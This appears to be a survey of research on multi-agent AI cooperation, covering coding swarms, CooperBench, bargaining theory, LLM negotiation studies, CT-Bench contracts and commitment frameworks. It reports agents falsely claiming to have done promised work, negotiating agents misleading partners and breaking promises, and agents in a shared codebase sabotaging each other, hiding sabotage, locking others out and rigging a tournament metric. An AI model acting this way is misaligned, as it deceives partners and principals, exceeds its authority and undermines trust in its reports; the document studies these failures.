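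The comparison overstates the swarm's advantage, partly because the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm still used fewer tokens per flaw, about 100,000 compared with 310,000. But the independent agents had to search particular sections of each project's core code, while the swarm could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core. If only flaws in the core code count, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The model also mattered a great deal, and a swarm using Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

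The swarm's findings and methods are better evidence in its favour. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so a team that wants to find as many as possible has reason to run both. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. That seems plausible, but a fair test would need to give both searches equal budgets and the same freedom to choose where to look.

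In the largest such effort described so far, agents resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how they showed that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once, which could message each other but not other groups.

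OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. They also gave agents the solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes agents reached their result about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. This suggests that they spent far more effort on mathematics than on talking to one another.

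Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a group that pursues a hopeless approach wastes tokens but doesn't damage anyone else's work, and one correct proof is enough. The final check is also much stronger than in most pipelines. Another OpenAI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The messages' contribution is harder to judge because OpenAI didn't report a comparison with agents that couldn't communicate.

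Agents that are given a place to share information don't always use it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had a common memory store, but nobody told them to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 trials, GPT-5.4 mini agents in 26 of 49, and agents using a model from Google's Pro range in none. The differences came mainly from whether agents wrote anything into the store. In the main study, agents never succeeded jointly without coordinating.

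### When one agent holds the deciding fact

A merge can also fail if one agent knows something crucial and the others outvote it. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option. Individual agents held other facts that should have changed the decision, so the group could choose the right option only if those agents shared what they knew and the others listened.

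Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the facts weren't too difficult. Human groups have the same weakness. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and people who know something else either don't mention it or drop it once a consensus has formed.

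Telling agents to pay more attention to a lone dissenter wouldn't be enough, because the dissenter may be wrong or lying. More trust would help in the first test but hurt in another of Anthropic's tests, in which an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which scout was unreliable. Mythos 5 chose well about 85% of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

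### Two features, one codebase

Dependence between tasks is hard to avoid in software, because a change to one part of a program can break another. Anthropic's game-building swarms ran into this problem as they grew from 10 to 80 agents. The share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The researchers tried assigning agents to programming, art and testing teams, and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference.

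To see how much agents were avoiding shared files, the researchers also measured "code sharing", roughly the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made such avoidance difficult. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each has to add a different feature. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and a programmer can build both into the same program. But they often touch the same code, and in 77% of the tasks the experts' separate solutions conflicted.

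Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on a separate copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time. When they finish, a program merges their changes, using a small model to repair trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of them. In the solo setting, one agent builds both features. The table shows how many of the 652 tasks each model completed.

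| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Even the leading models succeeded about a quarter of the time when working in pairs, a little over half as often as one agent that did all the work. The loss was greatest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordinating. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

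In a later version of the paper, which Khatua and colleagues presented at the COLM conference in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three. So splitting such small jobs doesn't by itself explain why the agents failed. Lack of coding skill doesn't explain it either, because the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

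### Messages that prevent collisions but not failures

Messages made up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps in CooperBench but had almost no effect on their success. When the experimenters merged the code with an ordinary merge tool and no repairs, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20% of the time with messages and 14% without. After the program repaired the conflicts, they succeeded 28% of the time either way. For most of the other models, the final result was slightly worse with messages.

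The messages did help agents avoid merge conflicts. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 51% for other pairs. Agents also did better when they mentioned particular files and line numbers. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one failed task, the agents divided up the lines but never discussed what values their functions should use.

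Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed tasks by hand and sorted them by cause:

- In 42%, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but carried on as if it hadn't. For example, one agent explained where it would insert a block of code, and the other wrote its own changes as though that block wouldn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or the pair never made a promise that either could check. One agent undertook to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain it.
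- In 26%, communication itself broke down. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer, so both went on with assumptions that might not match.

The percentages are rough, because fifty records are a small sample and deciding on a cause takes judgement. The October version groups the failures differently and adds that agents have trouble using version control, the software programmers use to track and combine changes.

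Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange that shows how fluent language can hide a failure. One agent warned its partner that their versions would conflict if the partner added both a section heading and the first agent's code. The partner politely replied that it would add the complete section, including both.

The broken promises in CooperBench differ from defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents fail if the merged code fails, so neither gains anything by skipping a check that it promised to write. A penalty for breach would give them a stronger reason to keep their word, but they already had enough reason. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, so it couldn't see whether its partner had done the work and had to trust the partner's report. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes such reports harder to trust, because models learn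 to be wary of claims that they can't verify. They suggest that agents send proof with their claims, such as the exact first line of a new function, and test the combined code before declaring it finished.

Successful pairs sometimes did something similar without prompting. They confirmed who would do what, gave exact line ranges, or offered two complete plans so that the partner only had to pick one. This was rare, but it suggests that the models could already coordinate but didn't do so reliably.

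### Newer results

The models in the original CooperBench study date from 2025, and later results are better. In a report CooperBench published in May 2026, a single agent succeeded 56% of the time, and two agents sharing a code repository as equals succeeded 51% of the time. The pair still did worse than the single agent, but by much less than in the original study. A structured team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a common scratchpad reached 61%, and did about as well (62%) without its coordination protocol.

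That is good news for teams, but perhaps less so for cooperation among equals. A pipeline works largely because a lead agent keeps a list of who does what, and this arrangement requires someone with authority over both agents. The structured team was also the slowest, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 26 seconds for the two equals.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, had more success with agents that had no boss. Their agents can propose working rules, such as a review before anyone changes shared code. Once the group adopts a rule, the software applies it to whoever holds the relevant role. Pairs using this system passed 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks, or 79.1%. This isn't directly comparable to the 61%, because Du and colleagues left out 183 tasks they considered broken. On 47 tasks where they could compare pairs with a single agent using the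 same model, the pairs solved 28 and the single agent solved 26. The rules removed the usual loss from working in pairs, though a two-task lead is too small to show that pairs were better.

Success rates may also hide poor teamwork. *Beyond Task Success* (ICML 2026) examines this in Collab-Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where agents with different roles talk to each other to coordinate their cooking. The study added kitchens where either agent could finish the dish alone and a partner could only save effort. Across three model families, teams with high success rates often repeated work, answered requests late or never, and relied on an automatic checker to correct their moves. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. Prompting the agents to consider what their partners knew and wanted improved some measures but didn't reliably eliminate the failures.

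## How agents reach a compromise

The agents in CooperBench shared the goal of making the merged code work. When agents' principals want different things, the agents first have to settle who gives up what. One way is to compromise, with each side accepting less than it wants because both still do better than they would without a deal.

Suppose a shop's agent wants a delivery on Monday and a supplier's agent wants to make it on Friday, when its van will be in the area anyway. They might compromise on Wednesday, with the shop paying part of the cost of the extra trip. If the shop's agent accepts Friday and gets nothing in return, it has conceded.

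Compromise also differs from averaging answers. If one agent estimates that a journey takes 40 minutes, another estimates 60, and they report 50, neither has given up anything it wanted, and 50 may be wrong. A compromise doesn't have to fall in the middle either. If the midpoint between two proposed delivery days is Wednesday, when the shop is closed, a Friday delivery at a discount is better for both sides.

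A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. The shop's might be to buy from another supplier that can deliver on Tuesday at a higher price. No sensible agent accepts a deal worth less than its outside option, so the outside options set the limits of bargaining. Many deals usually fit within those limits, some better for one side and some better for the other.

### How to divide a joint gain

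Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few reasonable-looking conditions are enough to pick out a single deal:

- No other available deal would be better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- If some deals that the two sides would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.
- Measuring one side's payoffs on a different scale doesn't change the deal.

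The only deal that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options:

*(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)*

Here *u₁* and *u₂* are what the two sides get from the deal, and *d₁* and *d₂* are their outside options. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution.

For example, suppose two firms can earn 10 by working together. Without a deal, the first would earn 4 and the second nothing. An equal split of 5 and 5 gives the first firm a gain of 1 and the second a gain of 5, so the product of their gains is 5. A split of 6 and 4 gives 2 × 4 = 8, and a split of 8 and 2 gives 4 × 2 = 8. The product is highest, at 3 × 3 = 9, when the first firm gets 7 and the second gets 3. Each firm then gets what it would earn without a deal plus half of the 6 that the deal adds.

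An outside option can increase a firm's share of a deal even if the firm never uses it. If the second firm finds another partner that would give it 2, the deal adds only 4 to what the firms could earn separately, and the solution changes to 6 for the first firm and 4 for the second.

When money can change hands, as it can here, both sides end up with the same profit. Nash also gave an example without money, in which Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of these gains is 60, and no other exchange has a higher one. Bill's larger number doesn't mean he got the better deal, because each man's valuations are on his own scale.

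Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Bargaining agents usually meet none of these conditions, and incomplete information harms bargaining even when the agents are perfectly rational.

### When each side hides its limit

A buyer that learns a seller would accept $40 has little reason to offer $60. Sellers therefore have a reason to overstate the lowest price they would accept, and buyers to understate the highest price they would pay. If both exaggerate enough, they miss a deal that would have helped both.

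Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can ensure that a rational buyer and seller of a single object always trade when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The proof assumes that each side knows its own value for the object but only the range of values the other might have, and that these ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. It also assumes that either side may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and that no outsider contributes money.

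In the worked example, each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *v* asks for ⅔*v* + ¼ and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1⁄12. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

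With these strategies, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would produce a higher average total gain. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1⁄6 per negotiation, as much as the buyer and seller would together gain on average.

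Bargaining over more than one asset sometimes makes efficient trade possible. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two traders and two assets. If two firms each own one of two patents that are worth more together than separately, each may be willing to pay a great deal to complete the pair, which can make efficient trade possible. If one firm starts with both patents, the earlier impossibility result applies again. For assets that partly replace each other, efficient trade can be possible if one firm starts with both, but not if each starts with one.

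### How language models bargain

Language models seem to miss few deals. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna, and reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition. But the buyer's maximum price was always above the seller's minimum, so a worthwhile deal always existed and eagerness to agree did no harm. The experiment doesn't test the case Myerson and Satterthwaite described, where walking away is sometimes right.

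It does show how the models used private information. In some trials, one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the gain, depending on the model, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68%, although game theorists would expect the informed side to get most of it. The uninformed agents often opened with prices beyond the other side's real limit, while the informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more.

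The informed agents misled their partners rather than treating them generously, but gained nothing by it. In one negotiation, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. Another model, which judged the conversations, rated informed agents just above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means claims that are misleading but technically true. When the experimenters trained a small model to make larger profits, it struck better deals and became less honest. Training a buyer and a seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and lowered the total gain.

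Agents can also agree often and still make bad deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer that knew how much demand to expect negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller that didn't. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 such negotiations and agreed in 98.9% of them. The negotiations took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. If delay reduces a deal's value, those extra rounds used up 21% to 34% of the possible gain.

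The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. A contract that leaves one party worse off than no deal isn't a compromise. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which is fairly easy to set up when a program can calculate the profit from the contract.

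### A board game with promises

Bargaining theory usually leaves out what happens after the parties agree. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described the bargainers' plan as "an agreement that should be assumed to be enforceable". If a firm doubts that its partner will deliver, a promised payoff of 7 may be worth less to it than a certain payoff of 4.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduced CT-Bench, which tests agents that have to bargain without this assurance. CT-Bench is based on Colored Trails, a research game that Grosz, Kraus and colleagues described in 2004. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green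 chips for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise scores nothing.

In the main version of the game, players can't hand over chips in advance. Instead, one player promises to use its chips for a number of the other's future moves, usually in return for a similar promise. It can refuse when the time comes, and a player that already has what it needs gains 5 points by keeping its chip.

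The 80 boards put the players in three different bargaining positions:

- On 20 independent boards, both players can reach the goal with their own chips.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. Red has a good outside option and Blue's is zero.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models, mostly in games between two copies of the same model. The prompt told each agent to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. It also gave each agent a best route for both players, so the difficulty was in bargaining rather than finding a path.

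Without contracts, players failed to honour an average of 32% of the moves they had promised to pay for. Claude Haiku 4.5 defaulted on 1%, GPT-4.1 on 23%, and the small model Qwen-3-30B on 94%. These figures include cases in which a player had run out of the right chips, so not every default was deliberate. Both players reached the goal in 60% of games.

Some games paired different models on mutually dependent boards. Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which broke 28 of its 109. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1, it used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points in those games, compared with about 70 against Haiku.

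### Three forms of contract

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move, with up to eight turns to agree. They tried three forms:

- In a coded tile contract, the players agree who will pay for which squares. A judge model turns the agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and a program transfers the chips automatically. A player that can't pay when a transfer falls due scores zero.
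- In an ordinary-language tile contract, the players negotiate over the same things, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge model rereads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- In a points contract, each player can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. A program transfers the points at the end.

The table gives averages over all six models and all 80 boards. The last column covers only non-binding promises that players made during the game, in addition to any contract.

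| | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both players finished | Promised moves not paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Coded tile contract | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Ordinary-language tile contract | 75% | 57% | 33% |

The coded tile contract helped most, but it didn't make the agents much more trustworthy, as the last column shows. It helped because the agents didn't need to trust each other as much. They made 38% fewer non-binding arrangements than in games without a contract. When code enforced the contract, GPT-4.1 averaged about 50 points against Qwen-3-30B.

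On mutually dependent boards, contracts in ordinary language were worse than no contract. Both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded one. The terms were about as good as those of the coded contracts, with both kinds covering about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each player. Each player needed two, so the players still had to trade for the rest.

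With ordinary-language contracts, agents proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game and accepted 0.7, half as many as with coded contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason in their written reasoning 94% of the time, compared with 74% for coded contracts. They apparently treated having an agreement as proof that they had what they needed. A list of squares that both players must confirm probably makes a missing square easier to notice.

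The judge model doesn't seem to have been the problem. It made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, though that check doesn't cover moves it may have wrongly refused. Incomplete terms are also a wider weakness, since agents in the ContractSim experiments tended to leave out clauses covering changes in circumstances.

### Who gained on unequal boards

On asymmetric boards, the coded tile contract raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the score of Red, the player with the stronger position.

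Suppose Red can finish in six moves without help, which is worth 70 points, and Blue needs a single red chip. Together they can score 140. By Nash's formula, Red should get 105 and Blue 35. If each instead uses a chip for one of the other's moves, both score 70, so the whole gain from cooperating goes to Blue. Red gives away the 35 points it would have gained under Nash's formula.

Even on asymmetric boards, 49% of coded tile contracts gave each player the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a better deal would have required Red to work out the contract and a new route together, and that the models fell back on equal terms instead.

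Red did better when the players bargained over points. In 39% of the points contracts on these boards, only one player was to receive anything. In one negotiation, GPT-4.1 as Red demanded 20 points for a red chip and settled for 18, promising nothing in return. With the assumptions above, this deal leaves Red with 83 points and Blue with 57, so both beat their outside options. The 20-point limit on transfers rules out the 105 and 35 of Nash's solution. In games on asymmetric boards with points contracts, both players beat the scores they could have reached alone only 10% of the time. This never happened without a contract.

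Red also negotiated more points on asymmetric boards when the GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's positions and chips. It gained a net 12.9 points with that information and 5.1 without it, presumably because it couldn't tell how badly Blue needed Red.

Agents also misjudged outside options that were in plain view. In a sample negotiation on a mutually dependent board, Blue said it could reach the goal alone by a longer route, but no such route existed. Red could see the board but agreed that Blue didn't need its help, and included an extra green chip in its next offer.

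These results come from fairly small or old models, and newer ones may well bargain better. Apart from GPT-4.1, each model played each board only once with each contract. The comparison between forms of contract is more reliable, because GPT-4.1 played every board five times and the ranking stayed the same.

### Three agents and one codebase

The agents in CT-Bench know from the start that they will have to bargain, but in Anthropic's experiment, three copies of a model had to discover this while rewriting one Python program in different languages. They couldn't all succeed because the program could end up in only one language.

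Each model went through this 120 times, with up to four hours per run. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sometimes disguised their own sabotage. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent stopped taking part.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

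Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in nearly every run, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached an outcome within two hours.

Only the truces count as compromises, because an agent that becomes passive has given way and an agent that wins by force has made no agreement. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. Each gave up finishing its task immediately in exchange for escaping a fight in which no agent's version was likely to stay in use for long.

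A run can count as a truce even if an agent used force earlier in it. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. More capable agents could use force faster, so they can do a good deal of damage even if a high proportion of runs end in a truce.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament in which they would test how well the program performed in each language, and the winner would take over the codebase. This is a sensible way to settle a dispute over something that can't be divided. Before the result is known, each side has given up the certainty of winning for a chance of it. Nash noted in his 1950 paper that a fair bargain might leave it to chance which of the two bargainers gains.

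The choice of test affects how fair a tournament is. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript handed over the codebase as agreed.

### Compromise or failure

The Go agent was instructed to write a program in Go, but it helped settle on Rust. It arguably failed its principal. It had no permission to stake the task on a contest, and the contest measured speed, which its principal may not have cared about. A team that can only maintain Go code, for example, gets little from a fast Rust program.

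But the agent couldn't have delivered a working Go program just by refusing to concede. Its outside option was more conflict, which risked making the program unusable for everyone. Anthropic also points out that people leave a lot out of their instructions. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes has a size and a budget in mind, and someone who asks for a program in Go presumably doesn't want the agent to attack colleagues' work to get it. An agent that wins by force may therefore follow its instructions exactly and still not do what its principal wanted.

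Whether a concession is a failure depends on whether the principal does better than without a deal and whether the agent had the authority to make the concession. The loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment fail the first test. The concessions in the tournament probably pass it, but it is doubtful that they pass the second. Stopping to ask a human, as agents did in many of the truces, is safer on both counts when a human is available and the delay is tolerable. But there would be little point in having agents negotiate if they had to ask about every concession.

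In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained for real people without checking back with them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend in a week-long market on the company's Slack. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Colleagues trading in the same office had good reason to honour their agents' deals, so the market was a better test of bargaining than of enforcement.

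People were broadly satisfied. They rated the fairness of deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But an agent can strike a fair deal and still serve its principal badly. One agent bought the same model of snowboard that its principal already owned.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did.

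A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies, Alibaba's was the weakest seller despite being highly capable. When the buyer and seller used the same model, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The choice of model may therefore determine in advance how much a principal concedes.

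Principals have some control through their instructions, but the evidence is mixed. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest influence on the split was how patient the prompt made each agent, meaning how little it lost by waiting another round. These results are compatible because patience changes what an agent loses by holding out, which a tough manner doesn't do. In Liang and Xu's main experiments, both sides also knew how patient the other was.

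The people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus agents. Eleven of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other preferred what Haiku had got them.

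## What a commitment requires of an AI agent

Suppose the shop and the supplier agree on a Wednesday delivery, with the shop paying $40 towards the extra trip. Someone or something then has to get the van loaded on Wednesday morning. The supplier's agent's promise, however sincere it sounded, was worthless from the start if the agent was a program that answered one message and shut down.

### Keeping to a plan and owing something to a partner

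"Commitment" has two meanings in research on agents. In the first, which Singh calls psychological commitment in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, an agent keeps to a plan instead of constantly weighing up alternatives. Planning programs of the 1970s were designed to commit as little as possible in this sense, to keep their options open. The persistent goals of Levesque and colleagues are commitments of this kind. In the second meaning, which Singh calls social commitment, one agent owes something to another.

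An agent can have a commitment and a goal independently of each other. When an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats, it is committed to every passenger but can't have the goal of seating them all. It expects some not to turn up, and it compensates anyone it leaves behind. In another of Singh's examples, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to stop her from taking up another offer. Even if neither believes the camera will arrive, Bianca is committed to supplying it, and Alessia can complain if she doesn't.

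Social commitment suits AI agents because a partner can judge it from messages and results, without deciding what a language model intends. It also depends less on reliable communication. Levesque and colleagues build joint goals on mutual belief, but Singh points out that agents generally can't establish mutual belief through messages that may arrive late. If Alessia began to doubt that Bianca still thought Alessia wanted the camera, their mutual belief would end, but Bianca would still owe her the camera. Private goals do help with prediction, and Singh accepts that a competent agent is more likely to keep a promise if it also wants the promised result.

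### From offer to delivery or breach

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) describes a social commitment as having four parts: a debtor, a creditor to whom the debtor owes something, a discharge condition that the debtor has to bring about, and a context group, which is the community whose rules apply. On eBay, for example, the marketplace is the context group and may penalise a seller who doesn't ship.

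Most deals also depend on the other side doing something. The version in Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, therefore lists the debtor, the creditor, a condition and the action or result that the debtor owes once the condition holds:

*C(supplier's agent, shop's agent, the shop pays $40, the parts arrive on Wednesday)*

The supplier's agent creates this commitment by making the offer. The commitment is conditional until the shop pays. It then becomes "detached", meaning that the supplier's agent owes the delivery outright. The effect of later events depends on which stage the commitment has reached.

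| Event | Before the shop pays | After the shop pays |
|---|---|---|
| The parts arrive | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The shop's agent releases the supplier's agent | Terminated | Terminated |
| The supplier's agent cancels | Terminated, without a violation | Violated |
| The deadline for payment passes | Expired | Not applicable |

The parties can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later. Singh's 1999 paper adds delegation, which gives the commitment a new debtor, and assignment, which gives it a new creditor.

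The cancellation rule gives the shop little protection at first. Suppose the shop turns down another supplier on Monday because of the offer, and the original supplier's agent cancels on Tuesday before the shop has paid. The shop has lost its alternative, but the agent hasn't violated anything. Under Gilbert's account of joint commitment, the agent could not withdraw alone. Singh allows for stricter rules, because each group can set its own cancellation policy.

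Two conditional commitments can also leave both sides waiting. If the supplier will deliver only after payment and the shop will pay only after delivery, neither ever has to act. In the solution Meneguzzi and colleagues describe, the customer pays a deposit, the merchant delivers, and the customer then pays the rest, so neither has to risk the full amount by going first.

The agents also need to agree on what stage a commitment has reached. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, point out that this is hard when messages take time to arrive and agents observe different things. If the shop sends its payment and the supplier sends a cancellation before either message arrives, the supplier's agent may think it cancelled in time while the shop's agent expects a delivery.

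### When an agent may change its mind

In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings argued that commitments should be fairly stable but not irrevocable. Jennings's example is someone who has promised to play cricket tomorrow and then learns that a new garage will give a Ferrari to its first customer. Agents therefore need conventions, which are rules for when to reconsider a commitment and what to do about it, including whom to tell. Jennings thought that every method of coordination can be reduced to commitments and conventions.

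One of the sample conventions is for agents that can send only a limited number of messages. An agent drops a commitment if it has fulfilled it, can't fulfil it, or no longer has the motivation behind it. It then tells others according to how much they depend on it:

- If it has fulfilled the commitment, it tells every agent with a related commitment.
- If it has given up, it tells every agent whose own task can't succeed without its contribution.
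- It tells agents that would merely have found its contribution useful only if the communication channels aren't overloaded.

Each member of a team with a joint commitment must at least tell all the others if it is leaving the team or if the status of the shared goal changes. When one member drops out, the rest check whether the goal is still achievable. A fuller convention also covers what happens if the plan fails. The members look for a new plan with the same team, then for one with a different team, and abandon the goal only if there is neither.

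Unlike Levesque and colleagues, Jennings kept these duties out of the definition of commitment, so that agents can share one definition while using different conventions. This helps agents from different firms, which can negotiate the rules for withdrawing along with the rest of the deal. Singh wrote in 1999 that the clauses for revoking a commitment matter as much as the conditions for satisfying it.

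The sample convention would be dangerous between such firms, however. Once the shop has paid, the supplier may no longer have a motive to deliver, and the convention would let the supplier's agent drop the commitment for that reason. Jennings was mainly concerned with agents that share a larger task. Where principals' interests conflict, a lost motive can't be enough to end a commitment, because the creditor needs the commitment precisely when the other side has no motive to keep it.

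#### Too stubborn or too flexible

Suppose the supplier's only van breaks down on Tuesday. An agent that never reconsiders keeps the delivery in its schedule and tells nobody, although the shop still has time to buy elsewhere. An agent that reconsiders with every new order drops the shop's delivery when another customer offers more for the van on Wednesday. The shop can't rely on either agent, so it has to keep a second supplier ready, much as if it had no agreement.

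Agents that have no rule for stopping can also be expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025. The team running them found out when it received a $47,000 bill. In Ye and Tan's own experiment, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Pairs limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds used 90% fewer tokens than pairs with no token limit and up to six rounds. The pairs with the tighter limits solved 52.9% of the 70 problems, while the others solved 60.0%. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the limits may have prevented a few solutions.

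The experiments that Jennings cites on reconsideration do not clearly support the case for balance. Kinny and Georgeff found in 1991 that "bold" agents, which finished their current plan before thinking again, did better than more cautious ones at every rate of change they tested. But reconsidering took time away from those agents' task, and they worked alone, with no partner who needed to know that a van had broken down. Jennings also argues that a more sophisticated convention becomes much more valuable when the environment is uncertain and changes quickly.

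### Five conditions for a promise

A convention is useful only if the agent can keep its promise. The agent must be able to do what it promised, run again when the promise falls due, and remember the promise. It also needs authority from its principal and terms precise enough to check.

Ability depends on tools as well as skill. An agent that can write an excellent summary still can't email it without access to email. Ability also depends on the agent's other commitments. Jennings notes that committing to an action means committing the resources it requires, so an agent shouldn't promise the same van to two customers for the same morning.

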